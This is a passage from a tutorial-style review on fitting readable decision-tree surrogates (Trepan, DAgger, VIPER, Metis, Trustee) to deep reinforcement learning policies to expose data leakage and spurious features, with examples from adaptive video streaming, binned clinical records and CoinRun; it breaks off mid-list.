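# Using interpretable surrogate models to find spurious features and data leakage in deep reinforcement learning

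## Policies, surrogates and the two kinds of faulty input

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The network acts and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score does not show which inputs the network uses. A network can do well in training by relying on an input that will be missing, or will mean something else, once the system is in use. One way to look for such an input is to fit a small, readable model, usually a decision tree, to the network and have someone who knows the field read the model.

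### States, actions, rewards and policies

Streaming services cut a film into chunks of about four seconds and store each chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but a larger file. The video player chooses a bitrate before downloading each chunk. A large file on a slow connection drains the buffer of downloaded but unplayed video, and playback stalls. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained a neural network to choose the bitrate.

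The *state* is the set of input values the network receives at one decision. In the video player it consists of the data rate and the download time of each of the last eight chunks, the file size of the next chunk at every available bitrate, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left and the bitrate of the last chunk. With six bitrates on offer, that makes 25 numbers. The *action* is the bitrate of the next chunk, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. The *reward* is the score for one step. In the simplest version that Mao and colleagues used, a chunk at bitrate $R_n$ (in megabits per second) that causes $T_n$ seconds of stalling earns

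$$r_n = R_n - 4.3\,T_n - |R_n - R_{n-1}|.$$

The last term penalises jumps in quality. One second of stalling costs as much as a whole chunk at the top bitrate brings in.

The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps a state to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is the trained network. The video player's network outputs a probability for each of the six bitrates, while other policies output a single action.

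A good policy cannot simply take the action with the best next reward. Suppose the last chunk came at 1.85 megabits per second. Staying there earns 1.85. Moving up to 2.85 earns 2.85 minus 1 for the jump, which is again 1.85. The two actions differ only in what follows: a sharper picture for the rest of the film, against a greater risk of an empty buffer. The *Q-value* captures this. It is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards:

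$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right].$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards for the steps after it. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less; Mao and colleagues set it to 0.99. The value of the state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the expected return when the policy chooses the first action too, and the advantage of an action is $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$. Q-values show where a mistake would greatly reduce the return. A slightly oversized chunk does little harm when the buffer is comfortably full, so the Q-values lie close together, but the same choice causes a long stall when the buffer is nearly empty.

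### Why a tree is easier to read than a network

The video player's network is small by current standards. It passes recent measurements through banks of 128 filters and combines the results in a layer of 128 units. Its behaviour depends on many thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to a statement such as "when the buffer is low, ask for less", and the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the people who run such systems cannot locate the fault when the network performs badly. It also argues that these operators have little use for an account of which neurons fire, and need to know which inputs drive which outputs.

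A decision tree gives that directly. Each internal node compares one input with a threshold, $x_i \le t$, and sends the case left or right; each leaf holds an output. An invented tree for the video player might look like this:

```
Buffer at most 10 seconds?
   yes:  Last data rate at most 1 Mbps?
            yes:  300 kbps
            no:   750 kbps
   no:   Last bitrate at most 1,850 kbps?
            yes:  1,850 kbps
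            no:   2,850 kbps
```

Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule whose conditions must all hold. The third path is the rule "if the buffer holds more than 10 seconds and the last chunk came at 1,850 kilobits per second or less, request 1,850." The four leaves give four rules, which together cover every possible state. The tree also shows that only three of the 25 inputs affect its output. If one of those three were an input that no streaming engineer would use, an engineer reading the tree would notice it.

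### Surrogates and fidelity

A *surrogate* is a simpler, readable model trained to reproduce a network's outputs, which serve as its training labels. For the video player, an analyst would collect many states, record the bitrate the network picks in each, and train a decision tree to predict those picks. A tree trained on the original data, with the recorded outcomes as labels, may look similar, but it describes the data rather than the network.

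The idea goes back to the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik presented Trepan in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Trepan can query a trained classifier any number of times and builds a decision tree from the outputs. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) similarly generated new inputs for each branch of the tree, and they applied the method to control policies as well as classifiers.

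How far a reader can trust the tree as a description of the network depends first on its *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the two agree. For a tree $T$, a network $f$ and a test set $X$,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[\,T(x) = f(x)\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. Where the output is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, analysts use an error measure like the mean squared difference. Fidelity is a different thing from accuracy, which compares a model with the truth. On a heart-disease data set, Craven and Shavlik had a network with 84.5% accuracy and a tree with 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. On a set of DNA sequences the tree was right in 87.6% of cases but matched the network in only 85.7%. That second tree is a decent classifier and a weaker guide to the network, since about one decision in seven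 falls outside its description. The figure also belongs to the inputs in the test set. A tree that matches the video player's network on fast home connections may match it poorly on a train.

Such a surrogate is a *global* explanation: it describes how a model decides over all its inputs. A *local* explanation covers one decision, for instance by attributing a drop to 750 kilobits per second to the slow download just before it. Local methods can match the network closely around that one case, but an analyst has to choose which cases to look at. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) object in *AI/ML for Network Security* that the resulting picture depends on that choice and can mislead. When the location of a fault is unknown, a global explanation has the clear advantage of not requiring a guess about where to look, although a small tree has to simplify the network's behavior.

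### Leaked information and spurious features

*Data leakage* occurs when the training or test data contain information that would not be available when the system has to decide. The 2012 paper *Leakage in data mining* described it as information about the target that a modeller could not legitimately use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives a medical example from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict known labels. A study tried to predict high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. A new patient without a diagnosis would not have this entry yet, and a patient who already takes the drugs is already known to have the condition. The fault was visible in the list of inputs, and no surrogate was used to find it.

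An indexing error could cause the same fault in the video player. The player is trained in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions, so the simulator already holds the data rate of the chunk about to be requested. If that number ended up among the "past" data rates, the network would make excellent choices in simulation by using information that a real player doesn't have.

A *spurious feature* is available at decision time, but its correlation with the correct output breaks down when the policy is deployed. The standard illustration, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), is a network that learns to drive a car by copying recordings of human drivers. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light coincides almost perfectly with braking, so the network can match the driver's actions by braking when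 the light is on. On the road, the light still comes on only after the car brakes, so a policy that waits for it will not stop for a pedestrian. Researchers have proposed remedies since 2019, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes the problem as a persistent hazard of imitation learning, and cites recent robot policies that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

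Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation, however strong, as spurious if it is between the target and an input that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. In photographs of birds, a watery background is spurious if the task is to recognise waterbirds by their anatomy, but relevant if the task is to classify habitats.

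The literature uses these terms more loosely. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship that arises from how researchers collect, sample or process data. Their eight types include duplicates shared between training and test sets, which inflate a score without adding a suspicious input that a tree could expose. Sorting inputs by whether they are available at deployment is still useful because the two kinds need different repairs. A leaked input must be removed, since the deployed system will never have it. A spurious input may carry some useful information, and more varied training data can sometimes remove the false correlation.

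### Shortcuts and underspecification

A network has learned a *shortcut* when it scores well by using leaked or spurious features, without solving the intended task. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a shortcut works on an ordinary test set, whose examples come from the same source as the training data, but fails on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. The ordinary test set cannot reveal the problem because it contains the same false link as the training set.

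In deep reinforcement learning, a well-studied example of a shortcut comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent, the learning system that plays the game, must reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the experimenters moved it, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to move right. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how little the coin mattered. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moved right, with random jumps. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels, which was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. All three studies exposed the shortcut by moving the coin, without using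 a surrogate.

During the original CoinRun training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward, so the score could not distinguish between them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different predictors with about the same error on held-out data. The predictor it returns then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights. They retrained supervised networks for images, medical scans, language and health records, varying details of this kind. The resulting networks had near-identical test scores but behaved differently under stress tests, sometimes because they had picked up different shortcuts.

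Some shortcuts have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on more than the photograph shows, so the most accurate predictor on that data has to use them. Removing this shortcut requires changing the data, because retraining with a new random seed would not help. In the underspecified case, a sound rule scores just as well as the shortcut, and the training procedure may or may not have found it. Inspecting the data can then reveal a feature that a network could exploit, but cannot show whether a particular network uses it. This is a strong reason to fit the readable model to the network itself, and to fit it again after retraining.

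### The procedure in outline

To find a faulty input, an analyst first fits a readable model to the network and checks its fidelity. Someone who knows the field and the data then reads the model, picks out any input that should not matter or should not be there, and hypothesises how it got its influence. The analyst tests this hypothesis on the network with an *intervention test*, which changes or removes only that input to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

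Bastani and colleagues did most of this on a small control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They trained their policy with an older reinforcement learning method that computes values for a grid of states and uses no deep network. The extracted tree split on the cart's position, although the physics of the problem makes the right push independent of position. They traced this split to the simulator, which started every run from about the same place. As a result, position and velocity rose and fell together, and the policy could use one in place of the other. Checks against the policy itself agreed with the tree. They warned that the policy might fail from other starting positions but reported no test of this.

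Jacobs and colleagues point out that a single confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but that a model whose surrogate tree has no suspicious splits may still have faults the tree did not capture.

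## How leaked and spurious features get into the training data

Before training, code usually groups the recorded measurements into time steps, fills gaps and selects the columns that the network will see. Each of these operations can introduce a leaked or spurious input. Anyone who reads a surrogate tree has to know how this happens, because a column with a harmless name such as "blood pressure" may hold a value from after the decision.

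### Time bins in medical records

Researchers mostly train treatment policies with offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded decisions. Hospital staff make those decisions at irregular times. A doctor may act within minutes when a patient gets worse and then change nothing for hours. Most algorithms are easier to apply to regular steps, so researchers usually cut each stay into bins of equal length and reduce the measurements in each bin to one value, often the mean. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026 and found that 43 used data resampled this way. In research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the usual bin is four hours long. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun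 and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies, 11 of which use four-hour bins, and *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) still uses them.

A constructed example shows what can go wrong. A patient's blood pressure is 55 at 0:30, which is dangerously low. At 1:00 a doctor gives a drug that raises it, and by 3:30 it is 72, which is acceptable. In the four hours before all this the pressure was steady at 75, and in the four hours afterwards it stays at 72. The training example that comes out of this depends on how the code builds it:

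| How the code builds the example | State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual order of events | 55 | drug | 72 |
| State and action from the same bin, mean value | 63.5 | drug | 72 |
| State and action from the same bin, last value | 72 | drug | 72 |
| State from the bin before the action, mean value | 75 | drug | 63.5 |

When state and action come from the same bin, the state includes the reading from 3:30, two and a half hours after the doctor's decision. This is data leakage, which clinical data researchers call look-ahead bias. If the state uses the last value in the bin, the doctor appears to have given the drug to a patient whose pressure was 72. If many records look like this, the policy learns to treat patients whose pressure is already fine. The data also misrepresent patients at 55, since a bin ends at 55 only if nobody gave the drug in time or the drug did not work.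 When the policy is in use and the monitor shows 55 at 1:00, the policy has seen hardly any examples of successful treatment at that value. Using the mean distorts the state less, but it still makes the patient look healthier than they were when the doctor decided.

Frost and colleagues recommend taking the state from the bin before the one that contains the action. This removes the leak but can reverse cause and effect. In the last row of the table, the patient's blood pressure is recorded as 75 before the drug and 63.5 after it. The low reading that prompted the treatment now looks like its result, and a network trained on such records could learn that the drug lowers blood pressure.

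Reversals of this kind are common in real records. Frost and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a database from a Massachusetts hospital, to study 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading and 2,049 in which staff reduced it after a low one. In more than 70% of these cases, the reading and the response fell into the same bin, and the share grew with the width of the bin. The share was this high because staff responded quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading. If a reading comes at a random moment in a one-hour bin, a response 14 minutes later has a 77% chance (1 − 14/60) of falling into the same bin. For a four-hour bin, the chance is 94%. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate insulin adjustments into one.

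To test how this affects a policy, the same team used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. A network trained by trial and error acted as the clinician for 30 virtual patients, making decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The team built a data set from these decisions with the original timing, binned versions of it, and a version that treated every ten-minute step as a new decision. They trained three kinds of policy on each version, 50 times each, and tested the policies in the simulator with its irregular timing. All the policies trained on four-hour bins did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than the policies trained on the original timing.

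Look-ahead bias cannot explain this loss, because the binned versions already took each state from the preceding bin. The distorted records could explain it, and so could training the policies on regular time steps and then having them act at irregular ones. The ten-minute version contains no averaged values, yet its policies also mostly failed to beat the clinician, so a mismatch in timing does harm even when the measurements are not distorted. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may exaggerate the harm, because it has few inputs and its decision times are random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient is in trouble.

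Sun and Tang compared bins of one, two, four and eight hours, using real records from 18,377 intensive-care stays for sepsis. They too paired each state with the treatment in the next bin, so their study tests bin length, not look-ahead bias. They scored the policies by off-policy evaluation, which uses recorded decisions to estimate how well a different policy would have done. On their scale, 100 means that every patient survives, and the clinicians scored 94.09. When tested on one-hour data, policies from the more stable of their two training methods scored 96.26 with two-hour bins and 93.33 with eight-hour bins, but the confidence intervals overlap. On four-hour data, policies trained on one-, two- and four-hour bins scored within 0.05 of one another. The results support a modest preference for shorter bins, though Sun and Tang had no simulator in which to check the scores.

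Neither team fitted a surrogate model. Frost and colleagues found the reversals by counting events in the raw records, and they found the loss of performance by running the policies.

### Filled-in values

Imputation fills in missing values, usually with a model that predicts them from the values present. It leaks information when that model has access to the test data, and leaks the most when that access includes the test labels. The clearest case comes from supervised learning, where Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 studies that predicted civil wars and had published their code and data. One of these, from 2016, used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and reported an AUC of 0.94. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases of war above cases of peace, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

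More than 95% of the values in that study's test set were missing, and 70 of its 90 variables had no test values at all. The researchers had filled in the missing values in the training and test sets together, using a method that included the outcome, war or peace, among its predictors. For a test case that ended in war, the method therefore tended to fill in values typical of the wars in the training data, and the forest could use those values to identify the case as a war. When Kapoor and Narayanan repeated the analysis with an imputation model built from the training data alone, the forest's AUC fell to 0.64, below the 0.68 of one of the older, simpler models it had supposedly beaten.

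Kapoor and Narayanan also isolated the effect in a simulation with 1,000 cases of war, 1,000 of peace and a single input. The input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for war and 0 for peace. The two groups overlap so much that the best possible rule, a split at 0.5, is right only about 69% of the time. As they deleted a larger share of the input values and filled them in by the faulty method, accuracy on the test set rose.

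The fault spread because other researchers reused the filled-in data. One later study reported an AUC of 0.91 on it, and the corrected figure is 0.75. Two published critiques of the 2016 study missed the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan found it by reading and rerunning the code, without a surrogate, and they stress that nobody could have found it from the text of the paper. However, filled-in values sometimes cluster in narrow bands that leave a visible trace in a fitted model.

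Any operation that uses many cases at once, such as scaling the inputs or selecting the most predictive ones, carries the same risk. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that claimed 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans, but was withdrawn because its feature selection had caused leakage. Sasse and colleagues recommend splitting the data first and fitting every such operation on the training data alone.

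That rule is not sufficient for a policy, which makes a series of decisions about the same patient. Sasse and colleagues do not cover time series. In the blood-pressure example, suppose the code fills gaps by drawing a straight line between neighbouring readings. It will put the pressure at 2:00 at 63.5, halfway between 55 and 72. Both readings belong to a single patient in the training set, so no information passes between the training and test data, yet the state at 2:00 contains information from 3:30. Carrying the last reading forward would give 55, which is out of date but would be available to a deployed system.

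### Variables that exist only in the simulator or the log

A simulator has to store everything that determines what happens next, such as the friction of a floor, the position of an object behind a wall or the speed of a connection over the coming minute. Programmers decide which of these variables to copy into the state, and one wrong line of code can include a variable that the deployed system's sensors will not supply.

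The video player with the indexing error shows how a leaked feature can cause failures in real use. The faulty simulator gives the policy the data rate of the coming chunk, whereas a real player gives it the rate of the last download. Suppose a viewer is on a train, the last download ran at 5 megabits per second, and the train then enters a tunnel where the rate drops to 0.5. A policy that has learned to treat this number as a forecast requests the top bitrate. Four seconds of video at 4.3 megabits per second make 17.2 megabits, which take 34 seconds to arrive. With ten seconds of video in the buffer, playback stalls for 24 seconds. This reduces the reward by about 105 points, when the best possible chunk earns 4.3. In the faulty simulator, the same policy would have received the 0.5 in advance and requested the smallest file.

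Hidden variables do no harm if only the training procedure uses them. Many methods train a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and is not used after training. The critic can take the floor's friction as an input, for example, as long as the policy does not.

Logs cause the same trouble because people and programs fill in the entries later. The row for a hospital admission may contain the length of the stay or the final diagnosis, and nothing in the table marks these columns as unavailable on the first day. *Cracking the Black Box* (2020) gives an example from reinforcement learning. Hockey experts read a tree fitted to a Q-value network and noticed that it often split on the duration of events, which led the researchers to a leak in their data processing.

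No general test can separate legitimate features from illegitimate ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's journal article, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), divides other kinds of leakage into subtypes but does not subdivide the use of illegitimate features, because the judgement depends on the field and the problem. Its 21-item questionnaire asks researchers to justify the features they use, which leaves the judgement to people who know what each column means and when its value was produced. The questionnaire also covers only the columns as described, so it would miss the fault in the video player, whose documentation lists only past data rates.

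### Past actions as inputs

A policy's previous action is available when the policy has to choose its next one, so it isn't leaked. It can still be a spurious feature, because people tend to keep doing what they were just doing. In a hypothetical recording at ten frames per second, a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The rule "do what the driver did in the previous frame" is wrong only in the frame where the braking starts and the first frame after it ends, so it matches 598 of the 600 frames in each minute, or 99.7%. When the policy is driving, the previous action is its own, so a policy that starts without braking and follows this rule will never brake.

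The brake light on the dashboard indirectly shows the driver's previous action. To measure the effect of such an input, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, with and without the previous action as an input. The tasks were driving a car out of a valley, making a simulated robot hop, and playing three Atari games, where the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. Both groups reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. When the networks had to act for themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, they scored lower in play despite having lower error on the held-out demonstrations.

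The paper reports a similar pattern from an earlier driving study in a realistic video game. Networks that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded actions better than networks without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When driving, the networks with past positions did worse, covering a distance of 145 against 269 and averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely. All these systems learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the researchers found the fault by letting them drive and play, without using a surrogate model.

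Later work has found a version of this problem that more data cannot fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* studies a set-up in which a robot's existing policy proposes an action, a human operator corrects it, and a second network learns the difference. The second network receives the proposal as an input and also has to predict it as part of its output, since the correct output is the operator's action minus the proposal. It can reproduce that part exactly by copying its input. In the driving example, enough emergency stops in the data would at least penalise copying, but here copying is the exact solution of the training problem. The paper also notes that some researchers reject the causal account and attribute the failure to covariate shift, meaning that the policy's own actions lead it into situations missing from the demonstrations.

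Ordinary reinforcement learning offers some protection because the policy acts during training, so copying lowers its reward when it leads to bad results. The car that never brakes, for example, crashes. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this correction. Many of its methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and its states often include past treatment. In Sun and Tang's work, for instance, the network that prepares the states summarises all earlier measurements and doses. Past doses are legitimate inputs there, since a drug may keep working for hours, and deleting them could make the policy worse. Only an intervention test on the trained policy can show whether it uses past doses sensibly or simply repeats them.

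### Why test scores miss these faults

Test scores don't reveal these faults, or other shortcuts, because the test data contains them too. When a simulator produces both the training and the test episodes, its code writes the same forbidden variable into the state in both. In held-out demonstrations, the previous action is still the expert's, so a policy that copies it still scores well.

Off-policy evaluation has this weakness in a form that is harder to notice, because it looks like an independent check. One common method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a model to satisfy

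$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

over the recorded steps, where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(s')$ is the action that the new policy would take there. Another, weighted importance sampling, takes a weighted average of the returns $G_i$ of past patients:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is an estimate of how the doctors chose treatments, so a patient gets more weight if the new policy would probably have given them the same treatments. Every $s$, $a$ and $r$ in both formulas comes from the processed table. If the table shows patients at 72 receiving the drug and recovering, a policy that treats patients at 72 gets a good score.

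Frost and colleagues used the diabetes simulator to compare such estimates with the policies' true returns. On binned data, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the true ones. The same method was reasonably accurate on the data with the original timing and on the ten-minute version, so the large errors came from the binning rather than the estimator itself. Frost and colleagues suggest that training selects the actions that look best in the distorted records, and that evaluating the policy on those records then confirms the choice.

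A larger data set does not solve the problem. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove this in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* for a single decision in which processing has merged different patient histories into one record. The data determine a new policy's value only if the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing an action to the doctors' probability is the same for every history merged into a record. Otherwise, several values fit the data, no matter how many patients are added.

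For example, suppose half the patients with a mean pressure of 63.5 have fallen from 72 to 55, and half have risen from 55 to 72. Doctors see the difference and give the drug to nine in ten of the falling patients and one in ten of the rising ones, but after binning, both groups have the same record. 90% of the treated patients survive, so an evaluator who sees only the means will estimate that treating everyone would save 90%. But most of the treated patients were falling, and the same binned data could come from either of two cases. If all the treated falling patients survived and the drug killed all the treated rising ones, treating everyone would save 50%. If the drug saved all the treated rising patients and eight in nine of the treated falling ones, treating everyone would save 94%.

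A small p-value does not rule out a spurious gain either. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, ran five families of offline algorithms with 14 reward designs on the records of 44,894 stroke patients. Fitted Q-evaluation showed a gain of 0.0069 over the doctors (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee traces the apparent improvement to a confounded reward, one that reflects influences other than the treatment, and reports no overall benefit. The fault was in the reward rather than an input, but the evaluation failed to detect it for a related reason, which is that it used the same faulty reward to measure success.

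Testing a policy on data that have not gone through the same processing can expose these faults. Sun and Tang did this in part by scoring each policy on data with other bin lengths, although all their versions came from the same records and code. The usual advice to engineers, which Kapoor and Narayanan repeat, is to deploy the system on a small scale and watch what happens. This carries little risk for a video player, where the worst result is a frozen picture, but for a treatment policy it means a trial on patients. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three had run such a trial, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 had relied on recorded data alone.

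## Fitting a readable model to a trained policy

Most of the difficulty in fitting a surrogate is in choosing which states to train it on. The network can produce an output for any state, and CART, the usual algorithm for building a tree from those outputs, dates from 1984.

### Copying recorded decisions

CART starts with all the states in one group. It tries every input and every threshold, and keeps the split that makes the two groups most uniform. A common measure of uniformity is the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_a p_a^2$, where $p_a$ is the share of the group in which the network chose action $a$. Suppose the video player's network requests 300 kilobits per second in 40 of 100 states and 750 in the other 60, which gives an impurity of 0.48. Splitting at ten seconds of buffer produces a group of 45 states with 38 low requests and a group of 55 states with 2. The average impurity, weighted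 by group size, falls to 0.16. CART then splits each group in the same way until the groups are uniform or too small to split.

CART never revisits a split, so if a leaked input and a legitimate one separate the states almost equally well, small variations in the sample determine which one it splits on, and the other may not appear in the tree at all.

The simplest way to get the states is to run the network and record what it does. A tree trained on this recording can match the network well in the states the network visits but still perform badly when it makes the decisions itself. Suppose the tree errs in 1% of those states and an episode lasts 100 decisions. If it could recover from each error, it would make about one per episode. If every error instead leads to states for which it has no examples, and all its later decisions are wrong, an average of 37 of its 100 decisions are wrong.

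Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If each wrong decision adds at most 1 to the loss, a copy with error rate $\varepsilon$ can lose up to $T^2\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, and in some problems the loss does grow with the square of $T$. More recordings may not help. In one of their experiments, a linear model learned to steer a racing kart from a human player's laps on a track with no barriers. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. In another, a model that copied a planning program in Super Mario Bros. often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped from a distance, so the model had no examples of standing next to an obstacle. A tree that copies a reinforcement learning network has the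 same problem, although the teachers in these experiments were a person and a planner.

### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects states from the student's own runs. Applied to a tree and a network, it works as follows:

1. Run the network and record the states and its actions.
2. Train a tree on all the pairs collected so far.
3. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
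4. Look up what the network would have done in each of those states, and add these pairs to the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

If the tree for the video player requests too large a chunk, the buffer may drain to one second, which seldom happens when the network controls the player. Step 4 then adds the network's action at that buffer level to the data, so the next tree can learn it. Under DAgger, the possible loss grows with $uT\varepsilon$ instead of $T^2\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over afterwards. In the kart experiment, the student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

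A tree meant only for reading is never deployed as a controller, so its errors cannot compound in use. DAgger still helps to find faulty inputs because it widens the range of states. In the network's own runs, two inputs may rise and fall together, as position and velocity did in the cart-and-pole example. An inaccurate tree can reach states where they do not, and the network's outputs there show which one it relies on. However, the tree may use splits on states that the network would never reach.

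DAgger also needs an environment, such as a simulator, in which to run the tree. With only hospital records, an analyst can feed any state to a treatment policy and read its output, but cannot find out how a patient would have responded to the dose the tree chose.

### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) changed this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, which introduced an algorithm called VIPER. It follows DAgger's rounds, but before training each tree it draws a new sample from the collected states, choosing each state with a probability proportional to

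$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

VIPER weights each state by the difference between the network's estimated return from that state and its estimated return after the worst possible action. For example, a state with two actions whose Q-values are 10 and 9.8 has a weight of 0.2, while one with Q-values of 10 and 2 has a weight of 8. VIPER samples the second state 40 times as often, so errors there count much more when CART fits the tree, and CART itself needs no modification.

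The formula comes from the fact that the return a tree loses compared with the network exactly equals the sum of $V(s) - Q(s, T(s))$ over the states the tree visits, where $T(s)$ is the tree's action. Since the tree's action isn't known before training, VIPER assumes the worst one. A state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2 therefore gets a weight of 8, even if the only real choice is between the first two actions.

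The weighting makes trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to play the video game Pong. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched its perfect score, whereas DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. To score 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged robot run, the VIPER tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less than the network it imitated (4,014 against 4,189). *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that even VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

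A tree can earn as much reward as the network without describing the network's policy. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which each run starts in the middle of a long row of states. The best policy walks left and steps down just before the end to collect a large reward. A tree that always goes left agrees with this policy in every state except one, yet earns nothing. Another tree, which always goes right, disagrees almost everywhere but finds a reward nearly as large at the other end. By VIPER's measure, the second tree is better. That is sensible if the tree will replace the network, but an analyst reading the tree would learn about a policy different from the network's.

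The weighting also affects which faulty inputs an analyst can find. Suppose a leaked input decides the network's action in 30% of states, each with a weight of 0.2, and the remaining states each have a weight of 8. Only about 1% of the resampled data will come from states where the leak matters. CART may not split on the input, and if it does, pruning will probably remove the split. A leak that rarely affects the reward can therefore be missing from the tree even if it decides many of the network's actions. Leaks are easier to see when they have large consequences, as in the video player with the indexing error. There, the top bitrate causes a long stall on a slow connection, so VIPER would sample slow-connection states heavily.

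Q-values reflect the training conditions, including the fault, so they can understate how much the choice of action in a state will matter in use. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the Q-values could not identify the states in which ignoring the coin would later be a mistake.

When a network outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of a Q-value. A state where the network gives two actions probabilities of 99% and 1% has a gap of 4.6, and a state with an even split has a gap of zero. The gap measures the network's confidence, which may be high even in states where the choice hardly matters.

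Metis, the system that Meng and colleagues built for networking, adapts the same procedure. It records runs of the neural network, returns control to it whenever the tree strays, and adds the states from these corrections to the data. It then resamples the data with VIPER's formula and prunes the tree, which operators can run in place of the neural network. For the video player, resampling improved the score on 73% of the recorded connections, with a median gain of 1.5%. Meng and colleagues suggest that operators skip resampling if performance is not critical. An analyst looking for faulty inputs has more reason to skip it, or to fit one tree with resampling and one without and compare the inputs they use.

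### Trustee: working from a fixed data set

Jacobs and colleagues designed their algorithm, Trustee, for any trained model that returns an output for a given input. It requires neither Q-values nor an environment, so it also suits a policy trained offline. Most of the models they examined were supervised traffic classifiers, but they also applied it to the video player's network.

Trustee first replaces the labels in the data with the network's outputs. An inner loop then repeats these steps $N$ times:

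1. Draw a random share $M$ of the data and divide it into a training part and a test part.
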